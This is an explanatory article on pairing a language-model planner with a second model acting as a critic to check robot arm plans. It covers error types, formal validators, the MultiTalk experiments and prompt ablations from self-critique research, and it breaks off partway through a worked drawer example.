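# Using a second language model as a critic to check robot plans

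## Robot plans, the errors in them and the job of a critic

A large language model is a program that continues text. Since about 2022, roboticists have used these models as task planners. A person asks for something in ordinary words, and the model writes the steps a robot should take. These steps often contain mistakes. One remedy is to have a second instance of the model, given different instructions, check the plan for mistakes before the robot moves.

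The planner is the model instance that writes and revises the plan. The critic is the instance that reads the plan and accepts it or objects to it. Papers also call the critic an analyzer, judge, verifier or validator. A round consists of one proposal by the planner and one verdict from the critic, and rounds continue until the critic accepts a plan or the process reaches a preset limit. If the planner and critic are the same underlying model, the arrangement is self-critique, even when they run as separate instances.

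### From an instruction to a plan

A language model can write plans for a robot arm mounted on a table with a camera. Software turns the camera image into a list of detected objects, each with a label, a position and a size. This list goes into the prompt (the text the model receives), along with the person's instruction and a description of the action primitives (the basic commands the robot can carry out). The arm in *MultiTalk* (Devarakonda, Kaypak and colleagues, 2024) has only three: *grasp* closes the gripper on the object at a given position, *move* carries that object to another position and sets it down, and *home* returns the arm to rest. The model writes a sequence of these commands with their arguments, and ordinary code reads the sequence and passes it to the arm's controller.

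A language model may write steps that are not among the robot's available commands. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025), the usual precaution is to list the permitted actions in the prompt and add examples of solved tasks. *CAPE*, by Raman, Cohen and colleagues, went further and used a second, smaller language model to replace each free-form step with the closest match among the robot's known skills. This deals with commands the robot cannot read, but a valid command such as "put cereal on pantry" still fails if the robot never picked up the cereal.

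We can say exactly what went wrong there by using the standard definition of a planning problem. Aghzal and colleagues list its five parts: a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T* that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, an initial state, and a set of goal states *G*. A correct plan is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that starts in the initial state s₀, moves from each state to the next by the rule sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ), and ends in a state sₙ in *G*.

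A state is a list of facts, such as "the gripper is empty" or "the sugar box is at B". A precondition is a fact that must hold before the robot can carry out an action. An effect is a fact that the action makes true or false. *Grasp* requires an empty gripper and an object at the named position. Afterwards, the gripper is full and the position is free. *Move* requires a full gripper and a free destination.

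Now suppose a mustard bottle stands at A, a sugar box at B, nothing at C, and the instruction is to swap the two objects. The tempting plan is to grasp the bottle, move it to B, grasp the box and move it to A. It breaks down at the second step, because the box is still at B. (In the *MultiTalk* experiments GPT-4o failed this task in every run in which it planned alone, with neither a critic nor a physics simulator to check its plans.) A correct plan parks the bottle at C first:

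| After this step | Gripper | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | empty | bottle | box | free |
| grasp(A) | bottle | free | box | free |
| move(C) | empty | free | box | bottle |
| grasp(B) | box | free | free | bottle |
| move(A) | empty | box | free | bottle |
| grasp(C) | bottle | box | free | free |
| move(B) | empty | box | bottle | free |

The planner outputs only the first column unless it is prompted to include the other four. When they are left out, the planner has to keep track of them implicitly as it writes, and a critic has to do the same when it reads the plan afterwards.

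### Four ways for a plan to be wrong

Critics for robot plans are usually instructed to look for three kinds of error. A syntactic error is a step that the robot's software cannot read. A hallucination error is a step that refers to an object or place that is not in the scene, or to an ability the robot does not have. A logical error is either a readable step about real objects that violates a precondition, or a plan that runs to the end without reaching the goal.

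A fourth kind is the physical error, in which every step of the plan makes sense but the arm cannot carry it out safely. The forearm may hit a tall bottle as the arm moves to a free spot. A joint may reach its limit, or the arm may pass through a singularity, a posture in which it cannot move in some direction.

| Kind | Example on a table-top arm | What a checker needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
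| Syntactic | `move()` with no destination | the format of each command |
| Hallucination | `grasp(pear)` when no pear is on the table | the object list and the command list |
| Logical | setting the bottle down where the box still stands | the state after every earlier step |
| Physical | a free spot that the arm can reach only by knocking over a can | the arm's geometry and motion |

The right-hand column explains much of what a critic can do well. To catch the first two kinds of error, it only has to compare one step with a list, which a few lines of ordinary code could also do. To catch logical errors, it has to rebuild the state table above. Physical errors depend on numbers that rarely appear in the prompt. In one *MultiTalk* run, the critic approved a parking spot for the swapped object, and only a physics simulator showed that the spot was too close to the robot's base.

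Some errors are both logical and physical. "The destination is occupied" describes a collision, but anyone with the object list can work it out, so it makes sense to hold a critic responsible for catching it. The critic checks the plan only against this list, which can itself be wrong. If the camera software misses an apple that is on the table, a plan that uses the apple will look like a hallucination to the critic. If the software reports an apple that isn't there, a plan to grasp it will look fine.

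A benchmark of household tasks gives this division some independent support. In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran plans from 18 language models in two household simulators and sorted the failures automatically. Their "grammar errors" combine syntactic and hallucination errors, and cover output that their software could not parse, steps with the wrong number of arguments, and hallucinated objects or actions. Their "runtime errors", by far the more common group, are the precondition half of logical errors. These cover missing steps (fetching something from a closed box without opening it), steps in the wrong order, actions the object does not allow, and additional steps (opening a box that is already open). They separately scored whether plans that ran also satisfied the goal, which covers the other half of logical errors.

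Some papers classify errors differently. *HiCRISP* (Ming, Lin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a plan failure, where every movement succeeds but the robot does not end up in the intended state, from an action failure, where some movement cannot be executed. Action failures include both missing prerequisites and conflicts with the robot's constraints, so the category mixes logical errors with physical ones. Error counts from different papers are therefore hard to compare without checking how each paper classified its errors.

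### Sound validators

An older and stricter kind of checker, the sound validator, can catch logical errors. It accepts a plan only if the plan is correct under a formal model of the task. The best-known example, VAL, was first built for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans from competing programs (Howey, Long and Fox, *VAL*, 2004). *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), which trains a model to coordinate several planning agents, still relies on VAL for the final verdict.

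VAL reads models written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL model has two parts. The domain describes the types of object, the facts that can be true or false, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. The problem describes one particular task, with its initial state and its goal. In PDDL the *move* command from the example above might look like this:

```
(:action move
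  :parameters (?o - item ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (holding ?o) (clear ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?o ?to) (gripper-empty)
               (not (holding ?o)) (not (clear ?to))))
```

VAL first parses the domain, the problem and the plan and checks their types, to catch syntax errors and objects that the model does not contain. Then it steps through the plan from the initial state. At each action, it checks that the preconditions hold, deletes the facts that the action makes false and adds those it makes true. The plan is valid if every action can be executed and the final state satisfies the goal. VAL would stop at the second step of the faulty swap because `(clear B)` is false.

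VAL can also suggest repairs. King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'* gives the example of Bob, who owns a book worth reading but has not opened it. The reading action requires that the book be open or not worth reading. VAL therefore suggests either opening the book or making it not worth reading, since either change would satisfy the formula.

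A validator's soundness guarantee holds only relative to the model it is given. Howey and colleagues make a similar point about planning programs, whose soundness proofs hold only under their developers' interpretation of the planning language. For a robot, the larger gap is between the model and the physical world. If the domain file omits the gripper's width, VAL can accept a plan to grasp a box that is too wide. The stated goal can also be wrong. When Li and colleagues asked language models to turn the task "serve a meal" into a formal goal, every model put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate. A validator would have accepted any valid plan that achieved this wrong goal.

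Someone also has to write the PDDL model. *Training the Orchestrator* treats it as unreliable to have a language model produce the domain, problem and plan directly from a plain-language description. The main attraction of a language-model critic is that it needs no PDDL and can start from the same instruction and object list as the planner, but it does not provide the guarantee that a formal check does.

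### False acceptance and false rejection

A critic that isn't guaranteed to be correct can make two kinds of error. It can pass a wrong plan (false acceptance) or object to a correct one (false rejection).

On a robot, a false acceptance is usually much worse than a false rejection. It sends a wrong plan to the arm or to the next check, and if there is no further check, the arm may drop or crush something. A false rejection normally adds one more round, which takes a few seconds and two model calls. But it can also lead the planner to change a correct plan into a wrong one, which the critic then accepts, or use up the allowed rounds and leave the robot with no approved plan. Still, when the robot can do damage, a critic that is too strict is usually better than one that is too lenient.

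In an invented example, a planner writes 100 plans, of which 40 are wrong. The critic accepts 10 of the 40 wrong plans and rejects 6 of the 60 correct ones. Its false acceptance rate is 10/40, or 25%, and its false rejection rate is 6/60, or 10%. Of the 64 plans it accepts and sends to the robot, 10 are wrong, or about 16%, compared with 40% without the critic.

Many papers report these rates as "false positives" and "false negatives", but they use these terms in two opposite ways. Some papers treat the critic as a detector of good plans, so a false positive is a false acceptance. Others treat it as a detector of errors, so a false positive is a false rejection. The critic in the example has a false positive rate of 25% in the first usage and 10% in the second. The safest way to tell which rate is meant is to check the denominator, because an error rate computed over wrong plans is a false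 acceptance rate, whatever the paper calls it.

### How the critic became a separate model

The separate critic grew out of earlier work on feedback. *Inner Monologue* (2022) gave a language-model planner outside reports, such as whether the last action had succeeded, what was in the scene and what a person had answered. A report of success or failure, however, comes only after the robot has acted. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used no outside source. One model wrote an answer, criticised it and revised it, on seven text and code tasks that did not involve robots. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) split the work into an actor, an evaluator and a third role that writes down lessons for the next attempt. Their system completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks, in which a common mistake had been to act as if holding an item that the agent did not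 have. The evaluator for that result, though, was a hand-written rule that reacted to repeated actions and overlong attempts. Raman and colleagues addressed broken preconditions. Their environment checked each step and put a message such as "I am not holding cereal" into the prompt, and the model proposed a corrective action. On simulated household tasks, human raters judged 49.63% of the resulting plans correct, against 28.89% for SayCan, an earlier planner that scores the available actions one step at a time.

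*Self-Refine* had already shown a risk in replacing such outside checks with a model's own opinion. The method improved results by about 20 percentage points on average, but by almost nothing on mathematics problems. ChatGPT solved about 75% of those problems at the first attempt, and its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Even if all its objections had been to wrong answers, it would have passed roughly three quarters of the wrong answers. Madaan and colleagues found gains of more than 5% when an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong.

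Later in 2023 the critic became a distinct component of planning systems. *ISR-LLM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2023) put a validator in a loop with a language-model planner, and the survey *LASP* (2024) notes that either a language model or an external mechanism could serve as the validator. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) used one GPT-4 instance to write plans for formal puzzles and another to verify them, for up to 15 iterations. A year later, *MultiTalk* used the same pairing on a real robot arm, with two GPT-4o instances that received the same information about the scene but different instructions.

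## Setting up the planner and the critic

*MultiTalk* is a good design to study in detail because Devarakonda and colleagues published both prompts and the control loop along with their results.

### Two conversations with GPT-4o

The planner and the critic are separate conversations with GPT-4o, and ordinary code passes messages between them. Before the real arm (a Franka FR3 with seven joints) moves, a simulator built with the MuJoCo physics engine tests each plan that the critic accepts.

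In *Supplementary Material for MultiTalk*, both models get the user's instruction, the action primitives and the object list. The planner's prompt also includes the edges of the table, −0.15 < x < 0.45 and −0.62 < y < 0.62 (presumably in metres), with the arm's base at the origin. The critic's prompt omits the edges, because ordinary code checks them, but adds a list of relations between objects, such as one object being on, in or near another.

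The planner and the critic differ mainly in their jobs. The planner splits the instruction into numbered commands and writes a short reason after each. The critic is a "fault finding agent" that compares the plan with the instruction and a list of rules. It must reply either with the number of each faulty step and a description of the fault, or with only the phrase "Feasible Plan!" The fixed phrase lets the code recognise an acceptance without interpreting free text.

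The planner and the critic each have one conversation that continues for the whole task. The critic receives the full scene with the first plan, and after that only the revised plans and any new answers from the user. Because the conversation continues, the critic's earlier objections are still in its context when it reads a revision.

The planner can answer with a plan, ask the user questions, or output the phrase "Perception Rerun Required", which makes the arm move its camera and scan the table from another angle. It is supposed to request a new scan when the user asks for an object that is not on the list. This partly solves the problem of the missing apple. If the scan finds the apple, planning can continue, and if it doesn't, the planner has more reason to treat the request as impossible.

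### The control loop

Rewritten with the words "planner" and "critic", the published algorithm looks like this:

```
loops = 0
while loops < 10:
    output = planner(instruction, feedback)
    if output is a request to look again:
        feedback = new object list
    else if output is a question:
        feedback = the user's answer
    else:                                   # output is a plan
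        feedback = check_table_edges(output)
        if out of bounds: continue          # skips the counter below
        feedback = critic(instruction, output)
        if feedback is "feasible":
            feedback = simulator(output)
            if feedback is "success": break
    loops = loops + 1
return output
```

A plan has to pass three checks in a row. The code first compares the plan's coordinates with the edges of the table, which takes almost no computation. The critic then reviews the plan, and only if the critic accepts it does the simulator run it, checking for collisions, joint limits, singularities and misplaced objects. If a check fails, its message goes back to the planner, and the revised plan starts again from the first check. A plan revised after a simulator failure therefore goes through the critic again, which may catch any logical errors the revision introduced.

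Questions and new scans also use up loops, so ten loops can contain fewer than ten rounds of proposal and verdict. Devarakonda and colleagues set this limit to keep the running time down. They put the average cost of planner and critic calls combined at about $0.15 per finished plan, and do not give separate figures for the two models.

Anyone who reuses the printed algorithm should change two details, though the code behind the experiments may differ from it. When a plan goes off the table, the algorithm calls the planner again without increasing the loop counter, so it would never stop if the planner kept choosing positions off the table. After ten loops, it returns the planner's latest output, which might be a question, whether or not the critic and the simulator have accepted it. It is safer to count every call to the planner and to return a status with the plan, so that the arm moves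 only if the status is "accepted".

The critic has instructions to accept a plan that the planner keeps despite the critic's objections, so it can answer "Feasible Plan!" even when those objections haven't been resolved.

### Swapping a bottle and a box

One of the published runs shows every part of the loop. The instruction is to swap two objects on the table. The planner first asks which two, and the user names the mustard bottle, which is at (0.28, −0.5), and the sugar box, which is at (0.4, −0.5). The planner then goes through several plans. The important ones are given below, without heights, because the arm uses the height of the table for every command.

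| Step | First plan | Second plan | Final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grasp(0.28, −0.5) | grasp(0.28, −0.5) | grasp(0.28, −0.5) |
| 2 | move(0.4, −0.5) | move(0.15, 0.0) | move(0.35, −0.2) |
| 3 | grasp(0.4, −0.5) | grasp(0.4, −0.5) | grasp(0.4, −0.5) |
| 4 | move(0.28, −0.5) | move(0.28, −0.5) | move(0.28, −0.5) |
| 5 | | grasp(0.15, 0.0) | grasp(0.35, −0.2) |
| 6 | | move(0.4, −0.5) | move(0.4, −0.5) |
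| Critic | objects to steps 2 and 4 | accepts | accepts |
| Simulator | not run | rejects step 2 | accepts |

The first plan is the direct swap. The critic correctly flags that the sugar box occupies the target of step 2. It also flags the mustard bottle as occupying the target of step 4, which is wrong because the arm picked the bottle up from there in step 1. The critic seems to have checked step 4 against the original object list instead of the state of the table after the earlier steps. It still correctly rejects the plan, and the resulting repair is correct, but the same mistake could also lead it to reject a correct plan.

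In the second plan, the bottle goes to a temporary place at (0.15, 0.0). The critic accepts this plan, but the simulator rejects it and reports that the place is too close to the robot's base, since objects must stay at least 0.254 from the origin. That limit appears in neither prompt. The planner tries a few more places, using one loop for each, and ends up at (0.35, −0.2), about 0.4 from the base.

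Catching this fault didn't require a physics engine. Once the minimum distance is known, the code that checks the table edges could check that distance too, and the planner's prompt could include it from the start. The simulator is harder to replace for faults that depend on the arm's path, such as knocking over a can.

### What the critic adds

To find out what each part contributes, Devarakonda and colleagues ran eight tasks with the full system and with the critic, the simulator or both switched off. Each task had five layouts, with objects chosen from a sugar box, a soup can, a wooden cube, a mustard bottle and an apple. They ran each layout twice, so each success rate below is based on ten runs, and the experiment took 320 runs in total.

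| Task | Planner alone | With critic | With simulator | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Give me the (named object) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2. Give me something to eat | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3. Move every object across to the opposite side | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4. Put each category of object in its own quadrant | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 5. Arrange the objects in a square | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
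| 6. Swap two objects | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 7. Swap two pairs of objects | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 8. Arrange the objects in a straight line | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unweighted mean | 0.30 | 0.575 | 0.60 | 0.775 |

The means in the last row weight the paper's eight tasks equally and do not appear in the paper itself. They correspond to 24 successes in 80 runs for the planner alone, 46 with the critic, 48 with the simulator and 62 with both.

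On these averages the critic looks about as useful as the simulator, but the two help with different tasks. Adding the critic to a setup that already has the simulator produces 14 more successes, nine of them in tasks 1 and 2, where the robot hands something over. Adding the simulator to a setup that already has the critic produces 16 more, 12 of them in the two swapping tasks.

In Task 4, the planner never sorted the objects correctly by itself. The critic helped with the logic, but many plans still ended in collisions because tables with many objects leave little free space. Adding the simulator raised the number of successes from four to seven, which Devarakonda and colleagues describe as a 75% improvement.

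Neither part helped much with task 8, which combines arithmetic with many objects and a small workspace. Devarakonda and colleagues think the planner needed more than ten loops to solve it.

#### Handing something over

The instruction "Give me the soup can" leaves out where the can should go. On its own, the planner usually put the can down in an arbitrary place without asking. With the critic added, the critic pointed out the missing destination, and the planner asked the user and followed the answer. The critic had caught the planner making a decision that belonged to the user, an error that had little to do with grasping or moving.

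The prompts explain much of this. The planner's prompt first tells it to ask about any ambiguity, but a more specific line later tells it to proceed with its own interpretation if a task has several. The critic's prompt lists ambiguities to report, starting with a target location that the user did not specify and the planner assumed. Tasks 1 and 2 may therefore measure this difference in instructions more than any benefit of having a second model check the plan.

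An obvious control is to give the critic's list of ambiguities to the planner and leave out the critic. Devarakonda and colleagues did not try this, but a later experiment suggests it could work well. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) showed robot planners images with instructions that should not simply be carried out because they were ambiguous, impossible or based on a false assumption. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini held back or asked for clarification in 15.4% of cases, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview in 18.2%. Adding an explicit policy to the planners' prompts raised these rates to 88.3% and 90.8%, without a critic.

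These figures don't show whether the planner asks too many questions, because every instruction in the benchmark called for holding back. A planner that questioned everything would get a perfect score. A robot that asks where to put each object would soon annoy its user, and Devarakonda and colleagues wanted their planner to ask as little as possible. A fair test would mix clear and unclear instructions and also count unnecessary questions. Another option is to move the choice between acting, asking and refusing from the planner's prompt to a separate gate, as *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) does.

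The simulator also seems to help with task 1, raising the success rate from 0.1 to 0.4, although it has no information about what the user wants. When the simulation shows that the planner's own interpretation can't be executed, the planner may then ask the user the question it should have asked at the start. The difference is also only three runs, which could be due to chance.

#### Swapping objects

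With the critic's help, the planner succeeded in three of ten runs on task 6 and one of ten on task 7. Devarakonda and colleagues call these results misleading because, they say, the critic did get the planner to identify the need to put one object in a temporary place. The runs then failed because neither model had information about which places the arm could use. The planner usually started with x = 0, y = 0, where the arm itself stands, and without a simulator it got no feedback that it should try another place.

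The success rate in these two tasks therefore understates how often the critic repaired the logic of the plan. It is hard to say by how much, because there is no count of the failed runs in which the order of steps was right. In *Verify2Act*, Eze and Crick (2026) counted correct plans and successful episodes separately. Their planner, also GPT-4o, worked with a small table-top arm that put blocks into a bin, beside each other or on top of each other. Its plans were correct in 93.3% of 60 episodes, but only 53.3% of the episodes succeeded, because the arm often fumbled a grasp or a placement. From the success rate alone, many of these failures would have looked like bad planning.

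However, the simulator can lead the planner to the same insight as the critic, because it reports a collision when the plan puts the bottle on top of the box. With the simulator but no critic, the planner swapped two objects (task 6) in five of ten runs and two pairs of objects (task 7) in eight. Adding the critic raised task 6 to eight successes and didn't change the result for task 7. The critic can fix the logic of a swap, but these two tasks are weak evidence that a robot with a simulator also needs a critic.

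The simulator cannot detect whether a plan does what the user asked. In one example from the *MultiTalk* supplement, the planner and simulator, running without the critic, produced a plan that the arm could execute but that was wrong. In the same task with the critic, the critic corrected the plan in its first reply.

### Comparison with two earlier planners

Devarakonda and colleagues also compared *MultiTalk* with two planners that have no critic and in which the language model writes a program. In *ProgPrompt* by Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022), the program is a Python-like function that calls the robot's actions. It can include assertions, which check a precondition just before an action and run a recovery step if it does not hold, such as opening the microwave before putting the salmon in. In a household simulator, GPT-3 completed 34% of task runs when its example programs included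 assertions and 28% when they did not. In *Code as Policies* by Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), the model writes the robot's control code more directly, including loops, arithmetic on coordinates and calls to the object detector.

For the comparison, each method got five attempts at each of the eight tasks and passed a task if at least one of the five plans was feasible. *MultiTalk* passed all eight tasks. *Code as Policies* passed five, failing task 3 and both swap tasks, while *ProgPrompt* passed only the two handover tasks.

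This is weaker evidence for the critic than it looks. A method that succeeds three times out of ten would still pass this test 83% of the time, since 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. *MultiTalk* passes on the straight line, although it succeeded at that task in only four of ten runs in the main experiment. Devarakonda and colleagues also had to reconstruct the *ProgPrompt* prompts, because the originals for table-top tasks were not available. In their own tests on a real arm, Singh and colleagues gave *ProgPrompt* one action, which puts one object on or in another, and left out the assertions. A planner with that action has no natural way to place objects at chosen coordinates, so its failure to form a square or a line is unsurprising.

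Task 3 is the clearest sign that the planners differ in more than the critic. Both earlier planners failed to move the objects to the other side of the table, but the *MultiTalk* planner succeeded in all ten runs even without a critic. The difference must come from something else, such as the prompts or the available actions. The runs with parts of the system switched off are better evidence of the critic's own contribution.

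### What the experiment leaves open

Devarakonda and colleagues judged success by hand, based on the logic of the plan, whether the arm carried it out without errors, and whether the result matched what the user wanted. Some of these judgements need a tolerance, such as how crooked a straight line may be. A judge who knows that the critic was switched on may also rate a borderline plan more kindly. Hiding the condition from the judge would avoid this.

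With only ten runs per task, chance could also have a large effect on the results. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 49% to 94%, and five out of ten with about 24% to 76% (95% Wilson intervals, a standard calculation for small samples). The real uncertainty is probably larger because each layout appears twice, so the runs are not fully independent. The rise from one success to eight in task 1 is hard to explain by luck, but luck could easily account for the rise from five to eight in task 6 when the critic is added with the simulator already running.

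A bigger problem for anyone deciding whether to build a second model into a robot is that three comparisons are missing.

The planner did not reread its own plan in any of the conditions. It could receive the critic's rules after writing the plan and then look for faults in the same conversation, which would show whether the separate instance matters or just the checking. Results from a formal puzzle suggest that this would be a strong baseline. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), a model that criticised its own plans for stacking blocks went from about 56% correct at the first step to about 80% at the eleventh.

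The planner alone also had fewer chances to produce a correct plan. It could revise its plan up to ten times with the critic, but nothing prompted it to revise when there was no checker. A fairer control would let the planner write several plans and choose one, using the same total compute. It would probably still have failed tasks 4, 6 and 7, where the planner alone failed in all 30 runs, but it might have narrowed the gap in tasks 2 and 5, where the planner alone succeeded about half the time.

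The third missing comparison is a critic built on a different model. GPT-4o was both planner and critic throughout, so we can't tell whether another model would have noticed more of its mistakes. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested four models in every combination of judge and planner, including each model with itself. But its starting plans were household action sequences recorded from people, so the judges were not looking for errors their own model had made.

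These controls will soon be difficult to run on the original system, because OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o in its API on January 14, 2027. Anyone repeating the experiment with a newer model would first have to measure the planner alone again, because the critic would have less to correct if the planner no longer made the direct-swap mistake.

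## Writing the critic's instructions

The *MultiTalk* critic had the same prompt in every run, so we can't tell from the results which instructions mattered. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* by removing parts of a critic's prompt. Earlier studies had mostly found that language models judge their own plans badly, but Bohnet and colleagues got large gains from self-critique. Most of the gain disappeared when they shortened the critic's instructions.

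Their tasks are formal puzzles and don't involve a robot. The main one is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time between stacks and a table. The hand has four actions: *pick-up*, *put-down*, *stack* and *unstack*. *Pick-up*, for example, requires that the hand is empty and that the block is on the table with nothing on top of it.

### Checking one action at a time

The same model is both planner and critic. In simplified form, the algorithm is:

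```
history = empty
for step = 0 to 10:
    plan = planner(problem, history)
    critique = critic(problem, plan)
    if critique ends in "the plan is correct": break
    history = history + plan + critique
return plan
```

The planner's prompt usually contains 16 solved problems, along with every rejected plan and its critique. The critic gets only the problem and the newest plan, whereas the *MultiTalk* critic has access to its earlier objections. VAL, the sound validator described earlier, scores the final plan but is not part of the loop.

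The critic's prompt opens with the domain definition, which lists each action's preconditions and effects in PDDL. Three instructions follow, to be applied to each action in turn:

1. Take the action's preconditions from the domain definition.
2. Check whether they hold in the current state.
3. Apply the action and write out the resulting state.

The prompt then gives the problem and the plan, and includes an instruction to verify every action. The critic must finish with "the plan is correct", "the plan is wrong" or "goal not reached". The last phrase is for a plan whose steps all work but don't produce the requested final state.

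This is roughly what VAL does, except that a language model does it in text and can make mistakes. Writing out the state helps because the model can look up what it wrote for step 8 when it checks step 9.

In one published trace, the planner tried to pick up block b2 at step 9. The critic correctly rejected the plan because b3 had been on top of b2 since step 6. It also gave a false reason, that b2 was not on the table, although the plan had put b2 there at step 4. In a later check, the critic reached the right verdict but listed both "b3 is clear" and "b3 is not clear" as facts, because it had copied an outdated negative fact from one step to the next. To avoid this second error, the prompt can require a list of true facts only, with anything missing from it treated as false.

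### What each instruction contributes

For the main comparison, Bohnet and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. In the table below, each row after the first removes one more part of the critic's prompt.

| Critic's prompt | First plan correct | Final plan correct | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt with 8 worked examples | 56.2% | 79.7% | 6,300 |
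| No worked examples | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Also no domain definition | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Also no three-step instruction | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| Also no order to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3,400 |

The margins of error are about ±2.5 to 3 percentage points, so the shortest prompt gave no clear improvement over the first plan, even though it asked the model to verify the plan "as chain-of-thought", meaning to reason in steps before answering. A general request to think carefully was almost useless here, while detailed instructions for the same model added more than 20 points.

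The critic with the shortest prompt accepted plans sooner than the one with the full zero-shot prompt, which may explain why more than 40% of the final plans with that prompt were wrong. Each round takes two calls, and the loop ends when the critic accepts a plan. The call counts therefore work out to about 1.7 rounds per problem with the shortest prompt and about three with the full one.

Because the removals accumulate, the table doesn't show how the critic would perform without the three steps but with the domain definition. It also probably understates how much a robot's critic needs that definition. Blocksworld is a textbook puzzle, and a model can recall its rules from training. (The prompt without the definition still told the critic to take preconditions "from the domain definition".) Someone has to write down whether a particular gripper can open a drawer while it holds an apple,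 because a model can't recall that from training.

The eight worked examples added only 0.2 points, and they took a lot of work to make. Bohnet and colleagues wrote one by hand, generated the others by running the critic on training problems, and kept examples whose verdicts agreed with a validator. It makes sense to start without examples and spend the effort on the rules.

### Results on other puzzles and models

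The next table compares three conditions for Gemini 1.5 Pro: the planner's first plan, the loop with the critic, and the same loop with the validator instead. The last column shows the critic's gain as a share of the validator's gain, calculated from the published figures.

| Puzzle | Planner alone | With critic | With validator | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
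| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% | 86% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages. In Mini-Grid, a simulated robot finds its way through rooms with keys. Mystery Blocksworld is ordinary Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and facts, so that "pick up" might become "attack". Even with the validator, the planner reached only 37.3% in Mystery Blocksworld, so the main obstacle was writing a correct plan rather than recognising one. In Blocksworld with three to seven blocks, the critic was a bigger problem, and a gap of 13 points remained. Most of the critic's errors there were false acceptances, and it very rarely rejected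 a correct plan.

As in *MultiTalk*, the loop had more attempts than the planner alone, in this case up to 11 instead of one. But extra attempts help only if the critic can identify which plan to keep.

Results with other models were mixed. On Blocksworld with three to five blocks, the critic raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68.0% to 89.5% and that of GPT-4o, the model used in *MultiTalk*, from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, improved modestly on Logistics and not at all on Blocksworld. A good prompt seems to help only if the model can carry out the checks.

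Self-critique also helped more when the problems were written in PDDL than in ordinary English. In a side experiment with Gemini 1.5 Pro and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, it raised accuracy from 39.2% to 65.0% in PDDL, but only from 20.3% to 29.7% in English. The planner was also much worse in English, so this comparison doesn't isolate the critic. Most robot prompts are closer to the English version, which is a reason to be cautious about expecting gains as large as those in the table.

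All these models date from 2024. Current ones are much better at such puzzles, as the title of *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) indicates, and may need less guidance. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which tests models as judges of research and coding agents, found that weaker models were especially sensitive to prompt wording. The effect in Blocksworld may therefore differ in size for a 2026 model, but the critic will still need the particular robot's rules.

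### An apple, a mug and a closed drawer

The same method works for a robot plan. In this constructed example, an arm with one gripper faces a table with an apple and a mug on it and a closed drawer underneath. The user says, "Put everything on the table into the drawer." The arm has three commands:

| Command | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| grasp(object) | gripper empty; object within reach | gripper holds the object |
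| place(object, location) | gripper holds the object; location is the table or an open drawer | object is at the location; gripper empty |
| open(drawer) | gripper empty; drawer closed | drawer open |

The planner writes:

```
1. grasp(apple)
2. place(apple, drawer)
3. grasp(mug)
4. place(mug)
5. grasp(spoon)
6. place(spoon, drawer)
```

Two of the faults are visible without tracking anything. Step 4 has no location, which is a syntactic error. Steps 5 and 6 refer to a spoon that isn't on the object list, which is a hallucination error. To find the logical error, the critic has to follow the state:

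| Step | Preconditions | Gripper afterwards | Apple | Mug | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | empty | table | table | closed |
| 1. grasp(apple) | gripper empty: true; apple within reach: true | apple | gripper | table | closed |
| 2. place(apple, drawer) | holding apple: true; drawer open: **false** | | | | |

The critic should stop tracking here. If it kept tracking with the apple still in the gripper, it would also object to step 3 because the gripper is full. Repairing step 2 would remove that objection, so raising it would only add noise. The drawback is that the critic will not find an unrelated logical error later in the plan until the next round.

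Now suppose the planner fixes the format, drops the spoon, and inserts the missing action just before the placement. The new plan begins:

| Step | Preconditions | Gripper afterwards | Apple | Mug | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | empty | table | table | closed |
| 1. grasp(apple) | gripper empty: true; apple within reach: true | apple | gripper | table | closed |
| 2. open(drawer) | drawer closed: true; gripper empty: **false** | | | | |

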